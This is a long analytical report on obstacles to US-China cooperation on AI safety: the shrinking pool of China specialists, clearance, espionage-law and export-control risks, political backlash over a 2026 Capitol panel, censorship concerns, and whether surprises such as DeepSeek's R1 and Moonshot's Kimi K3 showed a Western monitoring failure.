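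The number of jobs matters as well as the number of students. Schneider guessed in 2022 that American think tanks and similar employers had only about 25 full-time openings a year for China specialists under 26. If, for illustration, one student in a hundred later applied for such a job, the students of 2018/19 would supply about 116 candidates, those of 2021/22 only two, and those of 2023/24 about 17. Employers would then have had more than four candidates per opening before the pandemic, but would now have fewer candidates than openings.

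Even if the share of applicants were higher, the number of jobs would still be the tighter limit. Schneider thought that $10 million over two years could double the number of young analysts entering the field, which is about $200,000 for each additional analyst. One of his reviewers, who had spent almost a decade at a Washington think tank, doubted that more money alone would help, because think tanks prefer to spend it on senior scholars and travel.

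### Whether the decline explains the shortage in AI risk

The fall in student numbers cannot have caused the shortage that AI risk organisations first complained about, because 80,000 Hours described it in February 2018, when more than 11,000 Americans a year were studying in China. Very few of them went on to work on AI risk, probably because the field was tiny and hardly any had heard of it. Anyone now in their thirties who works on Chinese AI policy was of student age before the borders closed.

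The fall could still make the shortage worse, but little of the Trust's evidence concerns AI. The working group confined itself to the social sciences and humanities, and its list of organisations contains no AI company or group devoted to AI safety. The closest is RAND, which does some work on AI. Some of the working group's findings still apply to AI, because an analyst who follows China's internet regulator needs much the same training as one who follows its courts or economic planners. The working group also wants universities to allow more leeway in lower-risk subjects, but this would do little for a machine-learning student hoping to spend a year at a Chinese laboratory, because security rules are strictest in science and engineering.

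The AI risk field is also small enough that the national trend need not limit its recruiting. With perhaps 25 to 100 people working on China, it might need only five or ten recruits a year, and it could find them among the 1,749 if it offered attractive jobs. But it would compete for them with the government, banks and companies, which want the same experience. It could also recruit in Europe or Asia, where worries about American security clearances do not apply.

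It is harder to say how much an AI analyst gains from having lived in China, because the working group did not compare analysts who had lived there with those who had not. Lampton argues that time in the country teaches people how others will react. When he first visited in October 1976, he noticed that factories lacked safety measures and that patients did not want to take medicines made in China. An AI analyst might similarly learn from informal conversations whether Chinese engineers take a safety standard seriously or treat it as paperwork, which is not clear from the text published online.

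### What can replace years in China

Taiwan has attracted more American students as mainland China has attracted fewer. It ranked 26th among their destinations in 2023/24, ahead of China at 30th, according to Open Doors' *Taiwan Fact Sheet 2025* (2026), and it hosted a record number the following year. Students can learn excellent Mandarin there, though they must get used to the mainland's simplified characters and political vocabulary. But they will not learn how a Chinese ministry works or meet the people who will run its AI office in fifteen years. Even the director of the Fulbright programme in Taiwan, who once taught in mainland China, fears that America is losing a generation of people with these connections.

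Singapore suits analysts better later in their careers. Much of the work there is done in English, so it is a worse place to learn Chinese, but Western and Chinese AI researchers can both travel there easily. An analyst who already reads Chinese could keep up contacts from Singapore without the difficulties of living in Beijing.

Researchers who grew up in China are probably the best substitute. In 2025/26 American universities had 254,458 students from China, 114,043 of them postgraduates, according to Childs. They already know Chinese, and many study computer science or engineering. If one in a thousand took up work on AI risk, that would be about 250 people, more than twice the highest estimate of the field's China staff. However, many would earn far more at an AI company, and some employers in Washington distrust applicants with family in China. Chinese computer scientists may also know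 little about China's internet regulator. This supply is shrinking too, as the number of Chinese students in the United States has fallen by almost a third since 2019/20.

Short visits do little to train a beginner, though they are much more useful to someone who already speaks Chinese and knows whom to look for. In 2023 Xi invited 50,000 young Americans to China over five years, and by 2026 Chinese state media reported that China had met the target early. Most of these visitors don't appear in the figure of fewer than 2,000 students a year, because most of the subsidised trips last one to three weeks and many of the visitors are still at school. The Trust expects the trips to have no direct effect on the supply of experts in the short or medium term.

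Online sources are plentiful, and translation software has made them much easier to use. But Yuen Yuen Ang, a political scientist then at the University of Michigan, told Congress in 2022 that the hardest part of working with Chinese documents was knowing enough of the context to interpret them, not collecting or translating them. Analysts can learn that context through experience in China, and perhaps also through years of reading under a good supervisor.

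An organisation could combine these substitutes. Someone who learned Mandarin in Taipei, works with a colleague from Shanghai and visits China twice a year could probably do most of the reading and analysis that the AI risk field needs. They would mainly lack former classmates in Beijing who answer their messages, since relationships like these take years to build.

### The comparison with Soviet studies

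Schneider cites the early Cold War to show that a country can fill such a gap. He writes that the Central Intelligence Agency had twelve Russian speakers in 1948. Over the following decades, the government and private foundations paid for a large expansion of Soviet studies, which in his view greatly improved American policy and lowered the risk of war.

Schneider gives no source for the twelve, and his claim about war is hard to test. The Cuban missile crisis came fourteen years into the expansion, and nobody can say whether it would have ended worse with fewer specialists. He wanted a funder to find out how much the expansion cost and whether extra scholars eventually stopped adding much. He also published comments from a CIA analyst who had long worked on China and doubted that a lack of understanding contributes much to the risk of war with the country. The analyst still supported spending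 more on expertise because it costs so little by military standards.

America had very few Soviet specialists in 1948, whereas it now has several hundred people who study China for a living and a large Chinese-speaking population. The task now is closer to replacing an older generation of specialists than to creating a new field, and that should be cheaper.

The Soviet case is somewhat encouraging because it shows that expertise can grow without much time in the country. The first specialists trained after 1948 had almost no chance to live in the Soviet Union, since regular academic exchanges began only in the late 1950s. They learned the language at home and worked from newspapers, speeches and interviews with refugees. The Americans who built this expertise still thought access was worth negotiating for. In 1968 they set up the International Research and Exchanges Board, which sent American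 scholars to the Soviet Union under a formal arrangement between the two governments.

The day before the September 2026 summit in Washington, Levine and Doshi proposed that Trump and Xi personally endorse specific programmes such as Fulbright, so that Chinese security services would be less likely to trouble the participants. During his visit, Xi instead invited 100,000 young Americans to come to China over five years. About two weeks later, Ng described the Fulbright and Boren programmes in mainland China as still suspended.

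## Political, legal and security risks of working with China on AI safety

Regular contact with Chinese scientists can make it harder for an American to work in government later, and the Chinese scientists may run greater risks by meeting foreigners. Organisations can lose access to China because of a diplomatic dispute, or attract hostile attention in Washington because of who spoke at an event. Cooperation could also do harm outside the AI risk field, for instance if a technique meant to make AI safer helps a government censor what AI systems say.

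### American clearances and foreign friends

Many US government jobs on China require a security clearance because they involve classified information. Since 2017 federal agencies have decided who gets a clearance under 13 common guidelines, which the Department of Energy's *Procedures for Determining Eligibility for Access to Classified Matter* (2017) reprints. The concerns listed in Guideline B, on foreign influence, include contact with foreign relatives, friends or colleagues that creates a "heightened risk" of pressure or exploitation, substantial business or property interests abroad, and behaviour abroad that leaves someone open to blackmail. Having lived abroad is not listed as a concern in itself. Officials should also consider whether the country has a record of seeking secrets from Americans, so a friend in China is a greater concern than one in Portugal.

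RAND notes that no single issue automatically disqualifies an applicant, because officials have to weigh everything they know about the person. But they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security, which puts an applicant with a complicated history in China at a disadvantage.

Guideline B, the foreign-influence rule for US security clearances, makes a clearance harder to get for someone who runs a dialogue with China than for a former exchange student. Officials can be less concerned about contacts that are casual and infrequent, as a student's usually become after a few years at home, or that were made on US government business. Neither exception covers a nonprofit employee whose continuing friendships with scientists in Beijing make them useful as a channel to China. That employee would have to rely on strong ties to the United States and a record of reporting all foreign contacts.

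People who have lived in China can still get a security clearance. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Matthew Pottinger, who worked as a journalist in Beijing from 1998 to 2005 and became deputy national security adviser in 2019. It thinks that people who worked for foreign media in China will have less trouble than those who worked for bodies tied to the Chinese government. We can't infer much about the odds from one success, and a refusal rate for applicants who had lived in China would be much more informative.

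People who already have a clearance must follow further rules, summarised in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*. Before a private trip abroad, they must submit an itinerary, wait for approval and attend a security briefing. They must also report continuing friendships with foreigners. The rules cover consultants and contractors as well as officials, and an agency may impose stricter ones, including bans. A former Pentagon official who still advises the government might therefore need permission to attend an unofficial dialogue in Beijing.

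The US government has some reason to worry. The US-China Education Trust writes that Chinese intelligence agents have approached American students in China and recruited a few. In the best-known case, Glenn Duffie Shriver, who had studied in Shanghai, took $70,000 from Chinese intelligence officers and applied for a job at the CIA. In 2011, a court sentenced him to four years in prison.

For most people in the AI risk field, a security clearance matters mainly because they may need one later. 80,000 Hours expects only a small fraction of jobs at the think tanks it recommends to require one. But many people join a think tank hoping to move into government, and they have to decide whether to make Chinese friends years before they know whether they will need a clearance.

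### Researchers with ties to China

Researchers who don't seek a security clearance can also come under suspicion. According to 80,000 Hours, in early 2025 the law firm Nixon Peabody noticed a sharp increase in investigations of researchers with ties to China. Law firms see such cases early, but they also sell legal defence, which gives them a reason to emphasise the risk, and the remark includes no figures.

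In January 2026, eleven Republican senators asked the Energy Secretary to keep Chinese nationals out of America's national laboratories, and gave protecting American AI as a main reason (Senator Cotton's office, *Cotton, Senators to Wright*, 2026). The laboratories do some of the government's most sensitive work on nuclear and biological risks, so a ban would keep Chinese scientists in America away from some of the best places to learn how to test AI models for those risks.

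Since 2020, Chinese citizens have had to pass government vetting and get an Academic Technology Approval Scheme certificate before doing postgraduate work in Britain in AI and other subjects with military uses. The requirement depends on the subject, whatever the purpose of the research, so it also applies to students who plan to study how to keep AI under control.

### Secrecy and espionage law in China

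China's Counter-Espionage Law already covered state secrets and intelligence. A 2023 revision extended it to other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests", without defining those interests. A 2024 revision of the State Secrets Law added rules on "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but would have some harmful effect on an official body's work if released.

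These laws make AI safety awkward to ask about. A foreigner might reasonably want to see a state laboratory's unpublished test results or an early draft of a standard, but could not be sure that either was safe to receive. Such a request might be routine between a Western laboratory and its partners. The laws probably affect visitors who interview officials and engineers much more than analysts who read published documents in London.

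The Counter-Espionage Law also lets state security officers stop a suspected spy from leaving the country. Under a separate law on entry and exit, courts can stop a foreigner from leaving over an unresolved civil case, such as a business dispute. The US-China Education Trust reports that incidents affecting American students and scholars remain extremely rare. This is less reassuring for someone studying AI accidents than for a language student, because few Americans have gone to China recently and those who have may have avoided sensitive subjects.

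Chinese participants usually risk more than foreign ones. They have no other home country to return to if the authorities object to a meeting, and their employer is often part of the state. According to the Trust, Beijing's calls for vigilance against spies have made some Chinese institutions less willing to host Americans. Time abroad can also count against Chinese job applicants at home. 80,000 Hours notes that more than six months of foreign study may rule someone out of certain police jobs.

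### How organisations lose access to China

In March 2021 the European Union, Britain and other Western governments imposed sanctions on Chinese officials. China responded with sanctions on European politicians, scholars and institutions, barring them from visiting China or doing business there. One target was the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin, which 80,000 Hours calls Europe's leading think tank on China. Sanctions like these would stop a convenor from working, because its work consists of meeting people, but an organisation that mainly reads Chinese documents could continue with fewer sources.

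The law that makes it hard for Western foundations to pay for work in China also restricts who can open an office there. A foreign charity must find an approved official sponsor and register with the police. The law bans political activities without defining them. Police officers might disagree about whether advising a ministry on AI rules is technical exchange or politics, so the charity depends heavily on its sponsor's goodwill.

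### American trade restrictions

In January 2025, the US government added Zhipu, the AI company now called Z.ai, to its Entity List (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). Companies need a licence to supply organisations on the list. The government added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the list, said it listed the academy for developing large AI models and advanced chips for defence purposes. It named no particular system or customer, so outsiders cannot judge the charge.

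Export Compliance Daily's *Chinese AI Academy Asks to Be Removed From Entity List* (2025) reported that the academy called on the bureau to reverse the decision and compared AI to electricity as a resource for all humanity. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a committee of officials from several departments can add an organisation to the list by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one. Any single department can therefore block the academy's removal.

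Both organisations matter to AI safety. Zhipu's chief executive signed the scientists' statement on red lines in 2024, and Elmgren and Guest had named the academy among the best Chinese partners for foreign safety institutes. MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) predicted that the company's listing would damage cooperation.

American export rules apply to software and unpublished technical knowledge as well as to chips, but generally not to published research. An American can read the academy's papers and discuss published work at its conference. Handing over an unreleased set of tests might require a licence, and a small nonprofit would have to pay a lawyer to find out. 80,000 Hours says that a job at a listed organisation could also make it harder to get an American security clearance or to work with American partners later.

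Organisations sometimes restrict more than the law requires, as NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, did in 2026. Its author policy linked to a US Treasury database that covers more restrictions than the conference has to follow, The Transmitter reported. The database includes dozens of Chinese organisations, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), Chinese professional bodies called for a boycott and withdrew funding for scientists who wanted to attend, and some Chinese scientists declined to help review papers.

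The conference apologised and reversed the policy after four days, explaining that it had meant to refer only to a list aimed at drug traffickers and terrorists. But the mistaken link on its website did lasting damage to one of the few places where Chinese and Western AI researchers meet in large numbers. A small safety group is at least as likely to make such a mistake, since it probably has no legal department.

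### The panel in the Capitol

The clearest recent case of political trouble over AI safety and China began on 29 April 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel in the Capitol on the "existential threat" of AI. The speakers were Max Tegmark, founder of the Future of Life Institute, an American group that campaigns on AI risk; the AI researcher David Krueger; and two of the Chinese advisers described earlier, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi. The Chinese speakers joined online, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* (2026). They proposed that the two countries look for ways to cooperate on safety standards, technical protocols and risk prevention, Pekingnology reported.

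Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent attacked Senator Bernie Sanders for "inviting foreign nationals to tell the United States how to regulate AI", Responsible Statecraft reported. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi, leading scientists from the two countries could sit down together, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026). Less than five months later, Bessent proposed to China that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents. He may see no contradiction, since officials, unlike a senator's guests, can speak for their country. But an organisation that arranges unofficial talks can't count on being safe from political attack just because the government is holding its own talks with China.

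In May the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a group that lobbies for American computing infrastructure, published *Foreign Influence in the Campaign against American AI* (2026). The paper called the panel the "culmination of an influence campaign" by Chinese state media, a network of left-wing nonprofits and foreign billionaires, and used opposition to new data centres as its main example. In June Senator Tom Cotton repeated much of this in a letter asking the Justice Department to investigate (Senator Cotton's office, 2026). He complained that two of the four panellists were "Chinese government affiliates". House Republicans asked the FBI for a briefing the same month. A July letter from Representative Gooden's office (2026) also asked the Justice Department to look into foreign influence on debates about AI. In September two House committee chairmen urged the tax authorities to investigate nonprofits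 that oppose data centres, according to *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026).

The evidence linking the panel to a campaign is weak. The Bitcoin Policy Institute documents that Xue and Zeng often appear in Chinese state media, where Xue has criticised American chip controls and Zeng has opposed "exclusive groups" of countries. It offers no evidence that anyone in Beijing arranged the invitation. It also says one of Xue's interviews took place less than three months before the panel, but its own dates put the gap at fourteen months. The reports behind the House request rely on funding relationships, overlapping messages and ideological alignment, according to E&E News' *Republicans probe China’s influence in data center opposition*.

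Chinese influence operations exist. In June 2026 OpenAI reported that users in China had used its models to write covert social media posts blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America’s AI Debate*, cites this as a reason to condemn Sanders's panel, but he also quotes OpenAI's finding of "no evidence of meaningful breakout". The posts he describes were about electricity bills and tariffs, not losing control of AI.

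Cotton does not accuse any American AI safety group in his letter. It might still worry such groups, because Xue and Zeng are among the Chinese experts whom foreigners can most easily meet, and Cotton used the mere fact of appearing beside them to support his request for a criminal investigation. Congress does want to know more about Chinese AI. House Select Committee on China's *House China Committee Urges Commerce Department to Expand AI Safety Institute’s Role* (2025) describes a May 2025 request by the committee's leaders, one from each party, for "better understanding, predicting, and preparing for" China's progress. An organisation can help meet that demand by reading Chinese documents with little political risk, but inviting their writers to Washington is now quite risky.

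### What a rival could learn

Safety research can make AI more useful as well as safer. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI follow human wishes, but it also helped turn language models into commercial products. Some safety tests are more directly dangerous. A good set of questions about building a biological weapon shows which steps are hardest, and the answers show how to do them.

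Dialogue is probably a minor route for such knowledge at present. In testimony to Congress in April 2026, Mahmood said that all the major American AI companies had accused Chinese companies of "distillation attacks", in which a developer trains its model on a rival model's answers. Rosen mentions a case of chip smuggling worth $2.5 billion. A rival can learn far more from millions of a model's answers than from two days of conversation about thresholds, and much safety research is already public. The danger would be greater in a joint technical project, where engineers share code and unpublished results for months.

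Either government could also use a dialogue to gather intelligence. Former American officials said in July that Washington would learn about China's weaknesses from safety talks, and Beijing could try to learn about America's in the same way. One vice-chair of WG9, the Chinese standards group on AI safety, comes from the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which Western security analysts have long linked to China's intelligence service. A foreign researcher who gives WG9 details of how American laboratories test for cyberattacks should assume that the service might see them.

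A milder problem is that Chinese institutions can use joint events for publicity. A week after the Capitol panel, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026) called the panel a "joint warning" by scholars from both countries. Xue leads that institute, and a platform in the US Capitol probably raised its standing in China. People who want Chinese officials to listen to Xue need not object to this. It would matter more if a Chinese institution implied that its foreign guests approved of the Chinese government's AI policy as a whole.

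### Safety work and censorship

A more serious objection is that work on AI safety may help the Chinese Communist Party control what people can say. The China Media Project bases this argument on China's standards for generative AI and on sample test questions that a key body in the drafting process helped to write. In those questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and academic research or public art can count as extremism. When the China Media Project asked Zhipu's chatbot the sample question about Taiwan's democratisation, the chatbot answered that there was no such process.

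The China Media Project notes that two scientists who contributed to the standards had also written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. It adds that some Western writers on AI safety consider helping authoritarian governments shape public opinion a catastrophic risk in itself. On that view, a project that made Chinese models more obedient could reduce one catastrophic risk while increasing another.

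Advocates of cooperation usually reply that the two countries can work on a few shared dangers without agreeing about speech. Chinese and American officials can both want to stop terrorists from making a pathogen, and a hotline for AI accidents does not require them to agree about Taiwan. The China Media Project agrees that scientists and policymakers are right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, but it objects to the belief that the two sides already mean the same thing by "safety".

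The risk that working with China on AI safety could aid censorship depends on the project. Incident reports and tests of whether a model can help make weapons are of little use to a censor. Methods that make a model reliably refuse requests carry more risk, since a developer can use the same method to block questions about nerve gas and about Uyghur culture. However, Chinese companies already censor their models effectively, so one more published method would probably add little.

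Mutual recognition of test results, which WG9's chair has proposed, could cause more trouble, because a foreign institute that accepted a Chinese safety certificate might also seem to endorse the political tests behind it. The institutes could avoid this by recognising results for each specific danger separately.

The two presidents reportedly agreed on "human control" of military decisions, but even this term may have a broader meaning in China. The day before Xi's July 2026 speech, the Party's main theory journal published an essay on the subject. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on the speech reads the essay as a sign that the Party may be moving towards an idea of control that includes preserving human judgement and power in general, while Western debates focus on superintelligence. A joint statement on human control could therefore hide a disagreement about who should control what.

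### How these risks keep people and money away

These risks reduce the supply of China specialists partly by restricting funders. In his 2022 article on the shortage of China researchers, Schneider assumed that American effective altruist donors could not pay mainland scholars for research aimed at changing Chinese policy or public opinion. He named Open Philanthropy and FTX, the cryptocurrency company whose founder was then a large donor. This is a well-informed adviser's view of what was possible, which is weaker evidence than a funder's own policy would be.

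Caution would still make sense for a large foundation. One small grant in Beijing could prompt a letter from Congress that embarrasses dozens of its American grantees, while any benefit in China would be hard to show. Berggruen and Minderoo did pay for the Brookings dialogue, but Western donors seem more willing to fund meetings between Chinese and Western experts than people in mainland China.

Risks that nobody has measured can also deter candidates. 80,000 Hours, whose readers include many potential recruits to the AI risk field, passes on what it acknowledges is a second-hand warning that a background in China, "and possibly even just visiting", could exclude someone from some Western government jobs. Some people early in their careers may well decide not to take the chance. 80,000 Hours also advises Chinese citizens, who would need the least language training, to consider the political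 situation before seeking work as China analysts at American think tanks.

Employers add their own restrictions. The US-China Education Trust found that universities' rules for protecting sensitive science now obstruct work on China in every subject, and 80,000 Hours suspects that some Western companies avoid dealing with China because they fear bad publicity. None of these sources measures how many people or grants the field has lost this way.

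### Precautions and what they cost

| Precaution | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Travelling with an empty laptop and phone | Unpublished work and the names of contacts | Money for equipment; no access to usual files |
| Meeting in Singapore or another third country | Visitors, from detention and exit bans | Fares; Chinese experts who cannot get permission to travel |
| Discussing only published work | Both sides, from leaks and breaches of export rules | Any discussion of the newest tests |
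| Keeping remarks anonymous | Chinese participants above all | Outsiders' ability to check what happened |
| Refusing Chinese money | The organisation's reputation in Washington | Western donors must pay for everything |
| Reporting foreign contacts promptly | A present or future clearance | Paperwork and some privacy |

Some of these precautions conflict. Anonymity protects a Chinese engineer who speaks frankly, but a suspicious senator would want to know about a private meeting with people close to the Chinese government. An organizer can reduce this conflict by publishing the meeting's date, funders and general subject while keeping individual remarks private.

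Refusing Chinese money also reduces the risk of falling under the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which Cotton mentions in his letter. This American law requires people who do political work at the request or direction of a foreign government or organisation to register with the Justice Department. Lobbying for a policy at a Chinese institute's request might make someone a foreign agent, but merely inviting a Chinese professor to speak does not.

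The US-China Education Trust recommends that travellers receive training before departure on secure devices, Chinese messaging apps and how intelligence officers approach foreigners. It also recommends that each traveller have a trusted contact in China who can give advice as conditions change. These measures are inexpensive, but newcomers, who most need such a contact, will find it hardest to get one.

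Online meetings avoid the risk of exit bans and the need for visas, but they can still draw political criticism. Xue and Zeng joined the Capitol panel from China and drew the same criticism they would have drawn in person. Online meetings also offer little chance for the private dinners that helped the Brookings group build trust.

The Trust found that American universities and study centres in China face the same problems with visas, legal compliance and travel advice but mostly handle them separately. AI safety groups are much smaller, so they could save more by sharing the work. One lawyer who knew American export rules and China's law on foreign nonprofits could probably serve all of the field's Western groups, and could tell them when they were being more cautious than the law requires.

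## Whether surprises about Chinese AI show that the West was not watching

Several times since 2023, a Chinese company has released a chip or an AI model that was better than most people in the West expected. These surprises alone do not show that Western governments, investors and AI researchers were watching China too little, though some people argue this and may be right. People can follow a subject closely and still be wrong about when something will happen. They can also be startled by news that had been available in English for weeks.

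### Three questions to ask about a surprise

A surprise shows a monitoring failure only if useful information was public and did not reach the people who needed it. Testing for this means asking whether the information was public beforehand and in which language, whether specialists reported it, and whether decision-makers read their reports. The right remedy depends on the answers.

| What happened before the surprise | What probably went wrong | What might help |
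|---|---|---|
| The company kept its work secret | Nothing that more reading could fix | Personal contacts or intelligence work |
| Details appeared only in Chinese and no specialist reported them | Too few people were reading Chinese sources | More analysts who read Chinese |
| Details appeared in English but few people read them | Inattention | Technical staff who follow Chinese laboratories |
| Specialists reported the details but decision-makers did not read them | Specialists had no audience | Better links to officials and investors |
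| Decision-makers read the reports and still did not expect the event | The event was hard to forecast, or they misjudged it | Better forecasting |

The case for hiring more Chinese readers is strongest when the details appeared only in Chinese and nobody passed them on.

### DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. UTS's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* calls DeepSeek "relatively unknown" and reports that R1 beat OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and reasoning tests. OpenAI had announced o1 only four months earlier. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* explains that this seemed so odd because people in the industry thought progress depended on ever larger budgets.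 Some talked seriously of spending $100 billion on a single training run by 2027.

Most of what an outsider needed to know was public and in English. DeepSeek described its V2 model in May 2024 and released a preview of its reasoning model that November. In late December it published V3, the base model for R1, with a technical report that put the cost of the final training run at about $5.6 million. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* gives V3 a combined score of 94.1, compared with 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Hoover Institution counts five foundational DeepSeek papers from January 2024 to February 2025, with more than 200 authors in total.

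Some of the clues in Chinese were much weaker. Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'* notes that a DeepSeek company was one of thirty main drafters of a national standard planned in 2023, and that its Beijing address was next to an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. These details suggest official connections, but nobody could have inferred from them that the company was about to match OpenAI. A long Chinese interview with DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was more revealing, and ChinaTalk published an English translation in November 2024, two months before R1.

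Other specialists had noticed DeepSeek. In mid-2024 Sihao Huang, a fellow at RAND who had recently spent a year in Beijing, told 80,000 Hours that V2 was "quite impressive in terms of engineering". He also described a price war in which Chinese companies were cutting their prices by 90% to 99%. He had noticed the good engineering and low cost that later shocked investors. But he thought Chinese language models were one and a half to two years behind. He was counting from when OpenAI trained GPT-4 rather than from its release, which makes the gap longer, but even so he did not expect China to catch up so fast.

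This mistake mattered for AI safety. Huang said in the same interview that export controls had let the United States slow down and regulate AI without worrying that China was close behind. Anyone who had relied on a two-year lead to allow time for caution had much less time after January 2025.

It is harder to establish what decision-makers had read. A few days after the market reaction, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that V3 had been the real innovation and that his company had noticed it in December. He had an obvious reason to say so, but AI companies do study their rivals' papers. Institutional Investor's *Why DeepSeek’s Models Blindsided U.S. Tech Illuminati and Market Whizzes* calls DeepSeek "an open secret to many" but finds that R1 caught leading technologists and investors unprepared. Donald Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry, but that does not show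 what officials had been told.

Markets reacted late. On 27 January Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 17% of its value, or almost $600 billion. By then R1 had been available for a week, and the cost figure had been public for a month. But DeepSeek had become more famous over the weekend, because its app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart.

Many investors also misread DeepSeek's cost figure. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* explains that DeepSeek counted only what it would have cost to rent the chips for the hours it used them. The figure left out what DeepSeek had spent on buying thousands of Nvidia chips. Nvidia's share price recovered within months, and that July it became the first company worth $4 trillion, so the fall in its shares is a poor measure of how much R1 changed.

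The surprise at R1 is weak evidence of a shortage of people who can read Chinese. The important technical information was in English, and investors could have learned a lot by reading V3's report over Christmas. Specialists had translated the best Chinese source.

### Huawei's phone chip

In October 2022 the United States restricted China's access to equipment for making advanced chips. Ten months later, while US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo was visiting China, Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights, a Canadian firm, took one apart and found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made its main chip with a 7-nanometre process. American officials had hoped to keep SMIC from working at that level.

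The warning signs were public in both Chinese and English. SMIC's co-chief executive, Liang Mong-song, wrote in a December 2020 resignation letter that the company had finished developing a 7-nanometre process, and the letter appeared in the Chinese press. In July 2022 TechInsights reported in English that it had found a chip made with that process in a bitcoin-mining machine. A year later, Reuters reported that research firms expected Huawei to return to 5G phones by the end of 2023 with chips from SMIC.

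Specialists had therefore reported both the process and the likely product. They could not find out how many working chips SMIC could make, which the company kept secret. Raimondo told Congress that the news had upset her but that she had seen no evidence of large-scale production. Having more people who read Chinese would probably not have settled that question.

The phone also did not show that the export controls had failed. Graylin and colleagues heard in Shanghai in 2026 that Huawei's AI chips were still roughly two generations behind the best international ones. Chinese laboratories trained their most advanced models largely on foreign chips, which they accessed through partners outside China.

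### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and promised to publish the model's weights by the end of the month, which would let anyone run it. According to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026), the model "all but erased" America's lead. *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026) quotes a market analyst who thought the release had cut the estimated value of OpenAI and Anthropic by $314 billion.

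By then, information about Moonshot was plentiful. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, had evaluated the company's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 and called it the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release. The following March, *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises Congress on China, reported that Chinese laboratories had narrowed the gap with the best Western models. A month later, *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (Caixin Global, 2026) reported that Stanford's annual AI Index had found a gap of only 2.7% between the two countries' top models.

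Other specialists were more doubtful. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes an April 2026 test by CAISI, which also believed that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* objected that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap, and it suggested that CAISI had a political agenda. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reported that Anthropic had spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than two leading Chinese companies combined. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) complained that the simple story of China certainly catching up got more attention than a complicated reality. An official who read all this in June would have known that a strong Chinese model was possible, but not that it would arrive in July.

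The first tests also suggest that some reactions to K3 were exaggerated. A week after the release, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a harder test of 41 software flaws, K3 never took full control of the program, whereas the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. K3 had beaten leading American models at designing the visible parts of websites, a useful skill but a narrow basis for saying that the American lead had gone.

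Share prices are again difficult to interpret. *Moonshot K3模型性能逼近美顶尖AI 低价震撼市场芯片股大跌* (2026), a report on the Chinese finance site 中财网, says Nvidia fell only 1.2%, while Z.ai, a Chinese rival of Moonshot, fell nearly 30%. Investors in Z.ai presumably already knew that China could build good models. They were probably worried about a local competitor that charged $15 for output that cost $50 from Anthropic's best model.

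K3 does not look like a case of the West failing to monitor Chinese AI. American officials had already tested an earlier model from Moonshot, K3's developer, and they and their British colleagues had results on K3 within a week.

### How far behind Chinese models are now

By the latest measures, the best Chinese models are about three to eight months behind the best American ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap from the first day a publicly available proprietary model matched the score of the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and by 3 December its successor, Fable 5.2, was at 368.

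Three other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index and has followed the two countries since 2023. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a similar index for computer security alone. CAISI runs its own tests, some of them private. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June 2026, performed about as well overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025.

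| Measure | Chinese model | Distance behind |
|---|---|---|
| Progress Index, December 2026 (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Computer security (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Overall, June 2026 (CAISI) | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Overall, April 2026 (Digital Watch) | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Average since 2023 (Epoch AI) | The best at each date | 7 months (range 4–14) |

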